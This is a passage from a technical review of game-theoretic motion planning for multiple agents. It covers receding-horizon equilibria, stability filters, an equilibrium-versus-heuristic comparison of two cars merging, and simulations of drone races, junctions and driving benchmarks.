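| Equilibrium | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | Factor $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 does nearly all the work | 24.0 | 1.06 | 0.20 |
| Both work | 6.6 | 14.7 | 0.33 |
| Agent 2 does nearly all the work | 1.10 | 44.7 | 0.20 |

The terminal costs determine which equilibrium the agents approach, and a small change in them can switch the outcome however long the horizon. If both terminal costs are 1, the recursion gives (9, 7), then (13.3, 5.3), (17.5, 2.7) and (21.6, 1.4), and agent 1 ends up doing nearly all the work. Raising agent 2's terminal cost to 3 gives (5.1, 16.3), (4.8, 19.4) and (3.9, 22.6), and the recursion approaches the equilibrium in which agent 2 does nearly all the work. The recursion moves away from the equilibrium in which both work unless the terminal costs are chosen very precisely.

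If a designer knows the equilibrium in advance and uses its values of $P_1$ and $P_2$ as terminal costs, the recursion stays at those values, and even a one-step horizon reproduces the equilibrium exactly. But a short horizon with poor terminal costs can make the system unstable. With terminal costs of 1 and a one-step horizon, $c$ is 2, so agents that replan at every step double the deviation each time. With a two-step horizon, they reduce it to 37% of its previous value at each step.

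### How long a horizon is enough

A planner usually does not know the equilibrium in advance. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Finite-Horizon Approximation of an Infinite-Horizon Feedback Nash Equilibrium*, therefore set the terminal cost to zero and ask when the recursion still converges. In their model each agent uses receding-horizon planning with its own fixed horizon and assumes that everyone else has the same one. Their sufficient conditions are

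$$a + 5\kappa\,\|C\|\,b < 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 5\kappa d < 1$$

Here $a$ is the largest factor by which a state can grow in one step if no agent acts. The agents' actions affect the next state with total strength $b$, and they affect the measured outputs, which the agents are penalized for, with total strength $d$. $\|C\|$ measures how strongly the state affects those outputs. $\kappa$ compares the cost weights and is large when an agent's own effort is penalized only lightly. So the system must settle on its own, and the agents must have only a weak influence on it.

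Each update then shrinks the remaining error at least by the factor

$$\rho = a + \frac{1-a}{10}$$

which plays the part that the response slope played for rounds of response. If the shortest horizon among the agents is $T$, each agent's cost differs from its equilibrium cost by at most

$$\frac{M}{2}\,\|x\|^2 \rho^T, \qquad M = \frac{2q\|C\|^2}{1-a^2}$$

where $x$ is the initial state and $q$ is the largest weight that any agent puts on the outputs. With $q = 1$, $\|C\| = 0.5$ and an initial state of size 1, a gap below 0.001 takes 14 steps if $a = 0.6$ and 171 steps if $a = 0.95$. The agents can calculate this before play starts, without knowing the equilibrium.

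The conditions are far from necessary. The two-agent example above, with $a = 5$, violates them, but its recursion still converges. Even when the conditions hold, the infinite-horizon game may have other equilibria, and the bound applies only to the one that a zero terminal cost selects.

Playing closer to the equilibrium also doesn't always lower a player's cost. In a simulation outside these conditions, Huang and colleagues gave three players a horizon of 5 steps and varied the horizon of a fourth. The fourth player's cost was 198 with a 6-step horizon and 1,752 with a 400-step horizon, compared with 1,016 at the equilibrium. A player with a 400-step horizon plans as if the others also looked 400 steps ahead, but here they looked only 5 steps ahead. With horizons of 5, 5, 5 and 6, all four players had lower costs than at the equilibrium. When the fourth player looked only 2 steps ahead,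 however, the system became unstable.

### When the recursion never settles

Outside such conditions, the recursion may not converge. Salizzoni and colleagues ran it on large numbers of random games. It always reached an equilibrium when the state was a single number, but did so less often as the state gained dimensions. In some games it cycled through several sets of policies, and in others it stayed within bounds but never settled. In one game where it never settled, the researchers found a stationary equilibrium by another method, but the recursion did not approach it from the terminal costs they had chosen.

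Salizzoni and colleagues prove that an exact cycle is itself a Nash equilibrium of the endless game, provided the agents carry out its policies in order. They also prove that a full round of the cycle always shrinks deviations. They have only numerical evidence that cycles occur, which can't settle whether exact cycles occur because a very slow drift can look like one.

This stability depends on agents using the policies in order, and replanning breaks that order. One simulated game, with four agents and a three-dimensional state, had a cycle of five sets of policies. Agents who carry out all five in turn bring the state back to its target, but one of the sets, used alone, multiplies some deviations by 3.2 at every step. Agents who replan at every step with a fixed horizon always solve the same problem, so they always use the same set. If their horizon gives them the set that amplifies deviations,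 those deviations grow more than 300-fold in five steps.

Looking further ahead does not solve the problem. Extending the horizon by one step moves the agents to the neighbouring policy in the cycle, and extending it by five returns them to the bad one. A designer who finds one horizon stable therefore still knows little about the next. Comparing the first-step policies for several consecutive horizons would reveal the problem before anyone acts on them.

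### Keeping replanning agents stable

When a single agent replans with a suitable terminal cost, it can always continue its previous plan, so its predicted cost falls from step to step. Engineers use this decrease to prove stability. In a game, the other agents replan too, and their new plans can make an agent's old plan worse. Tatarenko and Bemporad (2026) point out in *Stability Filters for Receding-Horizon Games* that agents can destabilise each other in this way even when each agent's own system is stable.

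The safeguard still holds in potential games, because all agents in effect improve one shared function. *Robust Receding Horizon Games with Additive Uncertainty* (2026) uses this to prove that agents converge to the neighbourhood of an equilibrium even under persistent bounded disturbances. The method needs a specially designed terminal cost and a set of safe states in which every plan must end.

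For linear-quadratic games in general, *Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games as Receding-Horizon Variational Inequalities* (Benenati and Grammatico, 2026) uses the cost of continuing with the equilibrium of the unconstrained game as the terminal cost, and proves that replanning is then stable even if the agents face constraints within the horizon. The equilibrium is *open-loop*, which means that agents commit to sequences of actions instead of rules that react to the state. *Fast Newton methods for linear-quadratic dynamic games* (2026) applies the same idea to vehicle platoons and crossings. If the short-horizon plan ends in a suitable set of states, it is the beginning of an equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game.

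Other researchers do not use a terminal cost. *Stability Certificates for Receding Horizon Games* (Hall, Liao-McPherson and colleagues, 2024) gave the first formal stability analysis of replanning in games. It provides a test that designers can run in advance, but no remedy for games that fail it. *Towards Closed-loop Stability of Nonlinear Receding Horizon Games* (Hall, Dörfler and Faulwasser, 2026) relies on the *turnpike* property, the tendency of long plans to spend most of their time near the same steady state. The paper shows that, under mild assumptions, this property ensures that agents who replan always have a plan that satisfies their constraints.

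Tatarenko and Bemporad's filter does offer a remedy. At every step it works as follows:

1. Compute the equilibrium over the short horizon as usual.
2. Check whether its first step would reduce a fixed measure of the distance from the steady state by a set percentage.
3. If it would, carry it out unchanged. If not, replace the plans with the closest set of permitted plans that achieves the reduction.

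A suitable set of plans always exists because the method applies only to systems that settle into a steady state on their own. If all agents hold their steady-state actions, the distance to that state falls fast enough.

The altered plans are generally not an equilibrium, but Tatarenko and Bemporad bound the gain from deviating and prove that it falls exponentially as the system settles. If no shared limit restricts the agents at the equilibrium, the gain grows only with the square of the filter's change to the plans. If such a limit is binding and agents would benefit from relaxing it, the gain can grow in proportion to the change.

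In the simulation, three players shared limits on their inputs and planned 5 steps ahead. The unfiltered equilibrium would at first have driven the system away from its steady state. The filter changed the inputs during the first six steps, by as much as 0.50 at the start and 0.03 at the end. After that, the players carried out their equilibrium plans unchanged.

The filter adjusts all the agents' actions together, so it suits a fleet under one operator, as does a shared rule for selecting equilibria. It handles limits on agents' actions, such as maximum acceleration, but not yet on the states they reach, so it cannot enforce a minimum distance between two cars.

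## A direct comparison: two cars merging around a barrier

The theorems are of little use at a merge. Small response slopes guarantee that a limited number of rounds is enough, but they also imply a single equilibrium, and a merge usually has at least two, one for each order in which the cars can go. In 2020 Dai and colleagues, then at Ford, examined how close limited anticipation comes to equilibrium by solving the same two-car game with and without it. They computed an equilibrium with an algorithm they call *betaNash* and compared it with the behaviour of adaptiveSeek, their planner with fixed forecasts and a short horizon.

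### The road and the cars

An unexpected barrier blocks one of two adjacent lanes. Each lane has one car, and both cars start at the speed limit of 31 metres per second (112 km/h). The experiment uses two starting positions. In the first, the car in the blocked lane is 80 metres from the barrier and the car in the open lane is 10 metres behind it. In the second, both cars are 80 metres from the barrier.

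The game lasts 8 seconds, in 40 steps of 0.2 seconds. At each step, each car chooses an acceleration and a steering angle, so its complete plan has 80 numbers.

The car in the blocked lane has to change lanes because it can't stop before the barrier. It would need 96 metres to stop at 5 m/s², the hardest braking the model allows without a steep penalty, and at its present speed it reaches the barrier in 2.6 seconds. It can move in ahead of the other car (a front merge) or behind it (a rear merge).

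Each car earns up to 1 point per step for driving at the speed limit. It loses points for jerky or harsh control, for straying from the middle of a lane or off the road, and for getting close to the barrier or the other car. Both cars use the same weights for these rewards and penalties. Dai and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and report that moderate changes make little difference.

### The risk premium

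Driving is uncertain, and a planner that modeled the uncertainty directly would have to average over many possible futures for every candidate plan. Dai and colleagues considered this impractical even for a single car. They instead added a *risk premium* to the utility, a penalty for being close to danger that reflects the unease drivers feel well before two cars touch. The cars can then plan as if every action had a single known result.

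When the two cars are in the same lane with their centres $d$ metres apart, the premium costs each of them very nearly

$$\frac{14}{1 + e^{(d-10)/2}}$$

points per step. That is 0.09 points at 20 metres, 1.06 at 15 metres and 7 at 10 metres, so following at 15 metres cancels everything a car earns by driving at the speed limit. When the cars are in the middle of different lanes, the premium practically vanishes. A similar premium surrounds the barrier.

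Control engineers call planning for a single expected future *certainty equivalence*. It is an approximation that ignores the spread of possible outcomes, and the premium has to make up for that. Suppose a car plans a gap of 15 metres but will end up with 10 or 20, with equal probability. Its average penalty will be about 3.5 points per step, but the planner counts only 1.06. A designer can correct for this by widening the premium, by an amount that depends on how well the planner anticipates. Dai and colleagues gave adaptiveSeek a wider premium around the barrier than they gave betaNash.

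### How betaNash finds an equilibrium

betaNash is iterated best response applied to complete 8-second plans:

1. Give each car a provisional plan, for example zero acceleration and no steering at all 40 steps.
2. Take one car, hold the other car's latest plan fixed, and search for the 80 numbers that maximise the first car's total utility.
3. Do the same for the other car.
4. Check whether either car could still gain by changing its plan alone. If so, go back to step 2, up to a set number of rounds.
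5. Otherwise stop, and let both cars drive all 40 steps.

The search method in step 2 is *basin-hopping*, which climbs to the nearest peak, jumps to a random point nearby and climbs again. Dai and colleagues describe the rounds as a negotiation. The cars' successive responses determine the order in which they go, and the algorithm has no explicit front or rear merges.

The method is guaranteed to converge in some classes of games, such as supermodular ones, but Dai and colleagues doubt that this game is supermodular. So although betaNash stopped in these runs, no theorem guaranteed that it would.

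They call the resulting equilibrium subgame-perfect, but their argument shows only that each car's plan remains optimal at every later step if the other car keeps to its fixed list of actions. A subgame-perfect plan must also be a best response after the other car has done something unexpected, and a fixed list of actions doesn't cover that case. If the car in the blocked lane pulled out early, the other would continue with its planned accelerations. So betaNash finds an open-loop equilibrium. Cars whose plans react to the state might reach a different equilibrium, and the experiment does not include them as a benchmark.

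### What adaptiveSeek leaves out

A car that uses adaptiveSeek does the following at every step:

1. Observe the position, speed and heading of both cars.
2. Write a script for the other car over the next 15 steps, or 3 seconds. If it might follow a particular path, such as a lane change, extrapolate that path. Otherwise let it continue with zero acceleration and no steering.
3. For each candidate pair of acceleration and steering angle, extrapolate the car's own path over the same 3 seconds.
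4. Score each candidate against the most dangerous of the other car's possible paths.
5. Carry out the best candidate for 0.2 seconds, while the other car does the same.
6. Start again from the new positions.

Each part of this procedure replaces something that betaNash takes from the definition of equilibrium.

| | betaNash | adaptiveSeek |
|---|---|---|
| The other car's behaviour | Best response, from known utilities | Script |
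| Period considered | All 8 seconds | Next 3 seconds |
| The car's own controls | A new pair at every step | One pair, mostly held constant |
| Doubt about the other's path | None | Prepare for the most dangerous path |
| When plans change | In rounds, before driving | Every 0.2 seconds, while driving |

With the script, a planner doesn't need to know the other driver's utilities, but its forecast of that driver no longer has to be correct. Under the script used in the experiment, the other car keeps a constant speed. If its projected path crosses the line between the lanes, it steers to the middle of the new lane using a formula from Stanley, the robot car that won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a driverless race. Otherwise it goes straight. So until the car in the blocked lane begins to turn, the other car's planner forecasts that it will drive through the barrier.

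A planner that prepares for the most dangerous path doesn't need to know the other driver's intentions. This safeguard did little in the experiment because the forecasting procedure followed only one path per car for each candidate action. Caution came mainly from how adaptiveSeek scores a path, averaging the reward for speed over the 15 steps but counting the collision penalty only at its worst moment.

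As a result, adaptiveSeek gives brief encounters far more weight than betaNash does. Suppose a candidate path brings the cars within 10 metres of each other, in the same lane, for one of the 15 steps. betaNash adds up the steps, so it weighs a loss of 7 points against the 15 points the car earns for its speed. adaptiveSeek weighs the same loss against an average reward of 1. The two algorithms therefore maximise different quantities even when every term in the utility is the same.

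Replanning makes up for some of these simplifications. A wrong forecast guides the car for only 0.2 seconds before it observes its surroundings again. A car can also brake at one step and accelerate at a later one, even though it never considers a plan that combines the two.

### The same merges, more slowly

Both algorithms produced a front merge from the first starting position and a rear merge from the second. In the front merge, the car in the blocked lane accelerates and then changes lanes, while the other car slows down to let it in and afterwards catches up. In the rear merge, the car in the open lane accelerates, and the car in the blocked lane drops back, merges behind it and regains speed.

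Dai and colleagues found the paths nearly identical. The main visible difference was that the car in the open lane swerved a little further aside in the equilibrium. Swerving further benefits that car too, because a wider gap lowers both cars' risk premiums.

The controls differed more. Those from adaptiveSeek were somewhat rougher, and Dai and colleagues describe the match as close "at least semi-quantitatively". With betaNash, both cars' acceleration and steering had returned to zero after 5 to 6 seconds. With adaptiveSeek, this took at least 2 seconds longer. The simulation lasted only 8 seconds, so the full delay may be longer.

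The forecasts may account for part of the delay. A car whose forecast has the other driving straight on has no reason to make room until the other starts to turn, whereas in betaNash each car responds to the other's whole plan from the first step. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to better coordination in the equilibrium, but they did not vary the simplifications one at a time, so we can't tell which one adds the most delay.

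### How much work the heuristic saves

According to Dai and colleagues, betaNash with $N$ cars and $T$ steps requires computation at least proportional to $N^2T$ for each round of responses, since every car compares its plan with every other car's at every step. They say the computation for adaptiveSeek is proportional to $N$. If every car has its own computer, the time per step need not grow with the number of cars.

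The drop from $N^2$ to $N$ requires each car to keep a list of its neighbours and ignore all other cars, as Dai and colleagues explain in a footnote. It does not come from limited anticipation. betaNash could also use such a list, limited to the few cars that might come within about 20 metres during the 8 seconds, because the risk premium is negligible beyond that distance.

The betaNash formula covers a full 8-second plan, while the adaptiveSeek formula covers a single step, which the cars repeat 40 times. If we count one candidate per decision, as in the earlier ten-car example, fifteen rounds of betaNash need no more comparisons between the cars than one drive with adaptiveSeek.

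The larger reduction in computation comes from the search for the best action. Basin-hopping could not reliably find the best action for adaptiveSeek, so Dai and colleagues tried every point on a grid. With 40 accelerations and 40 steering angles, such a grid has 1,600 points. A grid with 40 values for each of the 80 variables in a betaNash plan would have $40^{80}$ points.

On a real road, betaNash would also have to solve for a new equilibrium whenever events departed from the plan, which would widen the gap. So adaptiveSeek is very likely much faster, but Dai and colleagues don't report running times, how many rounds betaNash needed, or how fine the grid was.

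### How strong the evidence of closeness is

Dai and colleagues judged similarity by looking at plots, which can hide important differences between paths. A car at the speed limit covers about 250 metres in 8 seconds, so 5 metres is only 2% of the width of a plot of the whole drive. Yet narrowing the gap from 15 to 10 metres raises the risk premium from about 1 point per step to 7. Differences in control are also hard to see in the paths. A car that accelerates 1 m/s² too hard for one step and 1 m/s² too little for the next ends up only 4 centimetres from where it would otherwise have been.

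A deviation gain would have been more informative. Computing it would have taken only one run of betaNash's second step per car, with the other car repeating the 40 actions it carried out under adaptiveSeek. Dai and colleagues had already written the software, but they don't report the result. They also don't report either car's total utility, so we can't tell how many points were lost through the slower manoeuvre.

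The check on the equilibrium is also incomplete. Dai and colleagues changed each of the 160 decision variables in turn, with the others fixed, and showed that utility fell. A plan can pass this test even if changing several variables together would improve it. For example, if a car's utility is $-x^2 - y^2 + 3xy$, moving only $x$ or only $y$ away from zero lowers it, but raising both to 1 increases it from 0 to 1.

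The penalty for jerky steering makes the test especially easy to pass. If a car is steering steadily, a one-degree correction adds 3 points to that penalty, whether it lasts one step or twenty, because the steering angle jumps once at the start and once at the end. A single-step correction therefore adds the full 3 points but barely moves the car. BetaNash stopping is better evidence, since its search can change all 80 of a car's variables together. But basin-hopping may miss a better plan that is very different, such as merging behind the other car instead of in front.

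The game has more than one equilibrium. When Dai and colleagues started betaNash from random plans, it usually found a front merge from the first starting position, but occasionally found a rear merge. They found no other equilibria. adaptiveSeek always gives the same answer because it involves no random search. This is convenient, but the second equilibrium still exists, and a driver who expects the rear merge would still conflict with one who expects the front merge.

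The two algorithms may have produced the same order partly because they start from similar assumptions. If betaNash begins with the zero-action plans that Dai and colleagues suggest, the first car to respond uses a forecast much like the one in adaptiveSeek.

Agreeing on the order was also fairly easy, because there were only two possible orders and two starting positions. A rule that lets the car in the blocked lane go first only if it is already ahead would have picked the same order both times. Merging smoothly was harder, so the similarity of the paths matters more than the agreement on order.

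Some settings were specific to adaptiveSeek. The risk premium around the barrier takes effect about 5 metres before it in betaNash and 10 metres before it in adaptiveSeek. Dai and colleagues made this change, and set the horizon to 3 seconds, so that both cars would take the barrier into account from the start. At 31 metres per second, a car covers 93 metres in 3 seconds, just enough to reach a barrier 80 or 90 metres away. With a one-second horizon, the car in the blocked lane would not have reacted to the barrier until it was about 40 metres away, 1.3 seconds before reaching it. The experiment therefore doesn't test the lower end of the 1-to-3-second range they recommend.

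Dai and colleagues defend the different premium by treating it as part of the decision model, not as a physical cost, so a planner with a shorter horizon may need a larger one. That is reasonable if the aim is to build a good planner. But it makes the match weaker evidence about anticipation, because a designer who knows where the barrier is can compensate in advance for a short horizon.

Neither car used the other's utilities, and each forecast the other with a crude script, yet they merged safely and followed nearly the same paths as in the equilibrium. One round of anticipation with constant replanning can therefore come close to an equilibrium outcome in a game where the theorems don't guarantee it. Measuring how often this happens, and how much each car loses when it does, would require testing more starting positions and calculating the deviation gain.

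### From two cars to thirty

A two-car comparison also can't show how small errors build up along a line of traffic. Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, simulated 10 to 40 cars on a one-lane ring 314 metres long. Every car used a version of adaptiveSeek with a horizon of 1.3 seconds and assumed that the car ahead would keep its speed. In each run, one car braked gently for up to six seconds. The disturbance died out with fewer than 27 cars but grew into a lasting stop-and-go wave with 27 or more.

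Such a wave can persist without random noise. Huang and Hu (2025), in *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, a companion paper with the same main title, removed the noise and the differences between drivers from the model. Stop-and-go driving was still a stable long-run pattern at some traffic densities.

The waves leave room for improvement. When Shen and colleagues lowered one car's preferred speed to the best value, the average speed of all cars rose by 5.6% to 20.5%, depending on how many there were. But they did not compute the equilibrium on the ring, and cars at equilibrium might produce waves too, so the result doesn't measure how far adaptiveSeek is from equilibrium. It does show that a planner that merges smoothly with one other car can behave very differently in a crowd.

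The ring study is one of six follow-up papers that Dai and colleagues announced in 2020. Another, *Calibration of Human Driving Behavior and Preference Using Naturalistic Traffic Data* (2021), fits adaptiveSeek to recordings of 22 drivers. Both test the planner against human driving but don't repeat the comparison with an equilibrium. Two others, on a roundabout and on automated parking, were meant to give more examples of equilibrium plans coordinating cars better than heuristics do, but neither appears to have been published.

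The 2021 paper says that adaptiveSeek approximates the equilibrium well "at least in some simplified settings". Shen and colleagues later drop that qualification and write that the 2020 experiment explicitly showed the approximation, although the evidence is still one pair of cars and two starting positions.

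## Simulated racing, driving and robot teams

Other simulations use hundreds of starting positions instead of two, and in several, planners with different degrees of anticipation compete against each other. Most measure wins, collisions or computing time, so they are better evidence of how well limited anticipation performs than of how close it comes to equilibrium.

### Blocking and overtaking in drone races

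In a two-drone race, each drone wants to be further along the track than the other, so the game is zero-sum. Spica, Falanga and colleagues (2018), in *A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing*, built a planner for this game on iterated best response. Opponents do not share their plans, so each drone runs the whole procedure itself:

1. Start from a guess at both drones' plans.
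2. Compute each drone's best response in turn, holding the other's latest plan fixed.
3. Stop after a fixed number of rounds and compute one last best response for itself.
4. Fly the first step and start again, 20 times a second.

The number of rounds determines the degree of anticipation. A drone that skips step 2 plans with a fixed forecast, as an ordinary planner does. More rounds bring it closer to a game-theoretic planner but require more computation.

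Plain best responses are not enough for racing. A drone's score is its own progress $s_i$ minus the opponent's progress $s_j$. But while it computes a best response, the opponent's path is fixed, so $s_j$ is a constant and drops out. The drone then tries only to fly fast, never to block. Yet the drones must stay at least 0.8 metres apart, so each one's path limits where the other can go. Spica and colleagues therefore let drone $i$ maximise

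$$s_i(\theta_i) - \alpha\, s_j^*(\theta_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ is its plan, $s_j^*(\theta_i)$ is the furthest the opponent can get given that plan, and $\alpha$ sets how aggressive the drone is. Calculating $s_j^*$ exactly would mean solving the opponent's problem again for every candidate plan. The planner instead uses a linear approximation, the *sensitivity term*:

$$s_i(\theta_i) + \alpha \sum_k \mu_j^k\, \beta^k \cdot p_i^k$$

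Here $p_i^k$ is the drone's position at step $k$, and $\beta^k$ is the unit vector pointing from it towards the opponent. The number $\mu_j^k$ is how much further the opponent would get for each metre the separation rule was relaxed, and it comes from solving the opponent's own problem. It is zero when the drones are far apart, so the term vanishes, and positive when the opponent is stuck behind, so the drone gains by moving into the opponent's path. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\mu_j^k = 0.5$, moving 10 centimetres towards the opponent counts as much as 5 centimetres of progress.

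If the rounds converge and $\alpha$ is small enough, the plans satisfy the necessary conditions for a Nash equilibrium. These conditions only concern small changes of plan, so there could still be a better path on the other side of the opponent.

Spica and colleagues simulated 900 races, 150 for each of six pairings. The faster drone flew at up to 0.6 metres per second and always started behind the slower one, which was limited to 0.5. One rival planner used a fixed forecast in which the opponent flies straight along the track at full speed. Another reacted to nearby obstacles without planning a path and lost every race.

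Against the fixed-forecast planner, anticipation helped more in defence than in attack. When the game-theoretic planner had the slower drone, it kept its lead in the vast majority of races by moving sideways to block. When it had the faster drone, it overtook in only about 30% of races. It modelled its opponent as using the same planner, so it predicted a block and swung out further than necessary. The fixed-forecast planner instead predicted that the other drone would fly straight on regardless of collisions, so it often made room.

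These races do not show how many rounds are worth computing, because the number of rounds did not vary between pairings. Two fixed-forecast drones also never raced each other, so we can't tell whether a fast one would have overtaken more than 30% of the time or less.

### Learning the value of a position from solved games

Races between cars in Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Two-agent Motion Planning Strategies from Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, include that missing pairing. Their planner uses a fixed forecast and looks only one second ahead, but it gets its value for the position at the cut-off from equilibria solved in advance:

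1. Choose many starting positions for two cars, and compute an equilibrium of the next 2.5 seconds from each.
2. Record how far ahead each car ends up.
3. Train a small neural network to predict this lead from the starting positions.
4. During the race, plan one second ahead against the forecast, and add the network's prediction for the position at the end of that second.

In linear-quadratic games, planning over a short horizon reproduces an equilibrium exactly if the terminal costs are right. The network is meant to learn such a terminal cost for a game that has no simple formula. About 1,800 training examples were enough for one L-shaped track.

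The comparison planner was identical except that it valued a position only by the car's lead at the cut-off. One car was about 10% slower and started in front. Each pairing raced from 100 starting positions.

| Faster car's value | Slower car's value | Faster car wins | Faster car's average lead, in car lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | Consistently | 6.5 |
| Learned | Lead only | 100% | 8.1 |
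| Lead only | Lead only | About 50% | Not given |
| Lead only | Learned | 0% | −1.4 |

Changing only the value at the cut-off thus decided most races, although neither car reasoned through any rounds of response on the track. However, the forecasts were unusually good because the simulator gave each planner the other car's actual plan with random noise added, which a real opponent would not provide.

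Kim and colleagues also tested two cooperating cars at a crossroads without traffic lights, with eight combinations of routes and 100 starting positions for each. The comparison planner used only the two cars' total progress as its value. Averaged over the eight combinations, the cars gridlocked in 39% of runs with this planner, and both always had a permitted plan in only 32%. With the learned value, the cars never gridlocked, and they always had a permitted plan in 99% of runs.

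The comparison planner did worst when two cars from opposite sides both turned left, which ended in gridlock every time. Typically, both cars kept moving into the junction until they could no longer plan a way to avoid each other. A safety system then braked them to a standstill, and neither could move without breaking the separation rule. The cars had no agreed order for crossing. Bad forecasts were not the main cause, since the cars sent each other their plans. The learned value set an order by making it more attractive for one car to hang back and for the other to hurry.

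The average time to compute a plan rose from 0.072 to 0.088 seconds. For two of the route combinations it was 0.10 seconds, the whole interval between plans. The offline work is much larger. Each route combination had its own network and about 2,000 training examples, so one junction with two cars needed about 16,000 examples. A third car or a different junction would need new networks and examples.

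### Cautious and aggressive cars at junctions

An order can also come from different depths of reasoning. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control*, filled simulated junctions with level-k cars. A level-0 car plans as if all other cars were standing still, so in effect it expects them to give way. A level-1 car expects the others to behave like level-0 cars, so it is cautious. A level-2 car expects the others to be cautious and is aggressive.

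Every quarter of a second, each car chooses one of six actions, such as accelerating, braking hard or turning left. It looks four steps ahead, so it has 1,296 possible sequences to compare. To save time during the simulation, Tian and colleagues calculated many of these choices in advance and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network agreed with the exact calculation in 97.8% of test cases. If that rate holds while driving, each car will choose something other than its exact level-k action about once every 11 seconds.

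Tian and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations for each combination of levels, junction type and number of cars. Cautious and aggressive cars generally got past each other. Cautious cars sometimes deadlocked among themselves because each waited for the others, and aggressive cars sometimes collided because each predicted that the others would wait. Actions alternate by level here as in the go-or-yield table, where two cars of the same level choose the same action. Success rates fell as the number of cars grew. They were lowest for aggressive cars among aggressive cars, and highest at roundabouts.

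The cars' one-second horizon probably contributed to these failures. At the top speed of 5 metres per second, a car plans only 5 metres ahead, about its own length. The simulations varied the level but not the horizon, so they don't show how many of the collisions a longer horizon would have prevented.

Tian and colleagues then had one car estimate the level of each other car. After every step, it checks whether the other car's action was closer to the level-1 or the level-2 prediction, and raises the probability it assigns to the closer level. If it assigns 90% probability to the wrong level, it takes only two actions that fit the other level better for that level to become the more probable one. On a map with four junctions, this car's success rate per junction was close to that of the best fixed pairings (a cautious car among aggressive ones, or the reverse), so estimating the other cars'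 levels gave most of the benefit of knowing them.

In one run, the adaptive car and a cautious car still deadlocked at a roundabout, each waiting for the other for so long that the run counted as a failure. Tian and colleagues suggest a larger update step, but that would help only when the two levels predict different actions, because the belief does not change when they predict the same one.

The adaptive car also did better than a simple rule-based car, which gave way to any car within 14 metres whose path crossed its own. But this comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of modelling other drivers. When Tian and colleagues tuned the rule, distances between 11.5 and 13 metres worked well in all types of traffic. Distances of 7.5 to 11 metres were worst, because they made the car too bold in aggressive traffic and too hesitant in cautious traffic.

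More caution was not always safer either. In one run, the rule-based car stopped inside a roundabout for a car that was still far away. An aggressive car to its left, expecting it to keep going, hit it.

### Constant-speed forecasts in recorded traffic

In ordinary traffic, a simple forecast may be good enough. The nuPlan benchmark tests planners in scenes from recorded human driving in four cities. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) describes the entry that won the benchmark's 2023 challenge, which had a rule-based planner with constant-velocity forecasts at its core.

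The planner combines three possible paths (the centre of its lane and one metre to either side) with five target speeds. It simulates each of the 15 combinations for four seconds, assuming that all other road users keep their present velocity. It scores each for safety, progress and comfort, and follows the best one. The winning entry added a neural network, but only to adjust the later part of the planned path, which matters little when the car replans constantly.

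The rule-based planner scored 93 out of 100 when other cars replayed their recorded movements and 92 when they reacted. Neither version requires much negotiation. Replayed cars cannot respond to the planner, so a forecast of their movements can correctly ignore the planner's influence. Reactive cars adjust their speed to whatever is directly ahead of them, but they do not negotiate over who goes first.

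In 2024 Hallgarten and colleagues built a harder benchmark, interPlan, from altered nuPlan scenes. It includes construction zones, stopped vehicles and lane changes in dense traffic. Neither the rule-based nor the learned planners they tested could drive these scenes safely.

This suggests that weak interaction explains part of the nuPlan result, but interPlan is also harder in other ways. For example, a planner that never considers moving more than a metre from the centre of its lane will get stuck behind a stopped truck even if its forecasts are perfect. The crossroads test of Kim and colleagues is more informative about the effect of interaction, because its two planners had the same forecasts, horizon and manoeuvres. When interaction was strong, the planner that ignored it often gridlocked.

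### One step ahead or many

Another way to keep the interaction is to look for an equilibrium but only one step ahead. Panahandeh, Pirani and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory*, do this as follows:

1. List a few directions in which each road user could move next. Its present speed determines how far it moves.
2. Calculate each road user's cost for every combination of directions. Costs rise with distance from the intended path or goal and with closeness to others.
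3. Check each combination to see whether anyone could lower its cost by changing direction alone. If nobody could, it is an equilibrium.
4. Move everyone one step and repeat.

They compared this planner with two that optimise several steps together, in a test where an automated car turns left while another car drives straight on and a pedestrian crosses the road. Each planner did ten runs with random starting positions and speeds.

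| Planner | Average computing time for a 5-second scene |
|---|---|
| One step ahead | 1.01 seconds |
| Several steps, iterated best response | 46 seconds |
| Several steps, repeated linear-quadratic approximation | 178 seconds |

Only the one-step planner was faster than real time. With two more pedestrians, it needed 3 seconds. It also steered a real shuttle bus around a parked car that pulled out in front of it.

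The one-step planner saves time by simplifying the game as well as by looking less far ahead. It restricts road users to a few directions and leaves speed out of the game. A separate rule speeds up or slows down the automated car to avoid the nearest road user, assuming that everyone else keeps their speed. At a merge, the game therefore omits speed, which is the main thing the drivers have to settle. In some situations, step 3 may find no equilibrium because the planner does not consider randomised choices.

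Panahandeh and colleagues conclude from plots of a single run that all three planners plan and predict similarly. Even in that run, the two multi-step planners disagree. After 1.5 seconds, one predicts that the other car will swerve right, while the other predicts a swerve to the left. After 2.6 seconds, one keeps the automated car close to its intended path and the other takes it furthest away, with the one-step planner in between. Since the multi-step planners differ this much, the one-step planner's resemblance to them is weak evidence that it is close to an equilibrium.

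### Searching for an equilibrium, and choosing one

Instead of shortening the look-ahead, a planner can discard unpromising plans early. Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, combine two searches:

1. In advance, compute a network of one-second movements that each robot can physically make.
2. Extend the most promising set of paths, one path per robot, by one second.
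3. For each robot, hold the others' paths fixed and search for a cheaper path of the same length to the same end point.
4. If any robot has one, discard this set of paths and all its continuations. Otherwise keep extending until every robot reaches its goal.

Discarding the continuations is safe because each robot's objective is a sum over time. If a robot can improve its objective in the first three seconds and still arrive at the same place, it can make the same improvement in any longer plan that begins this way. Compared with an older method that keeps every candidate equilibrium, nested search was 1.5 to 2 times as fast on small maps and 100 to 1,000 times as fast on large maps with many possible movements.

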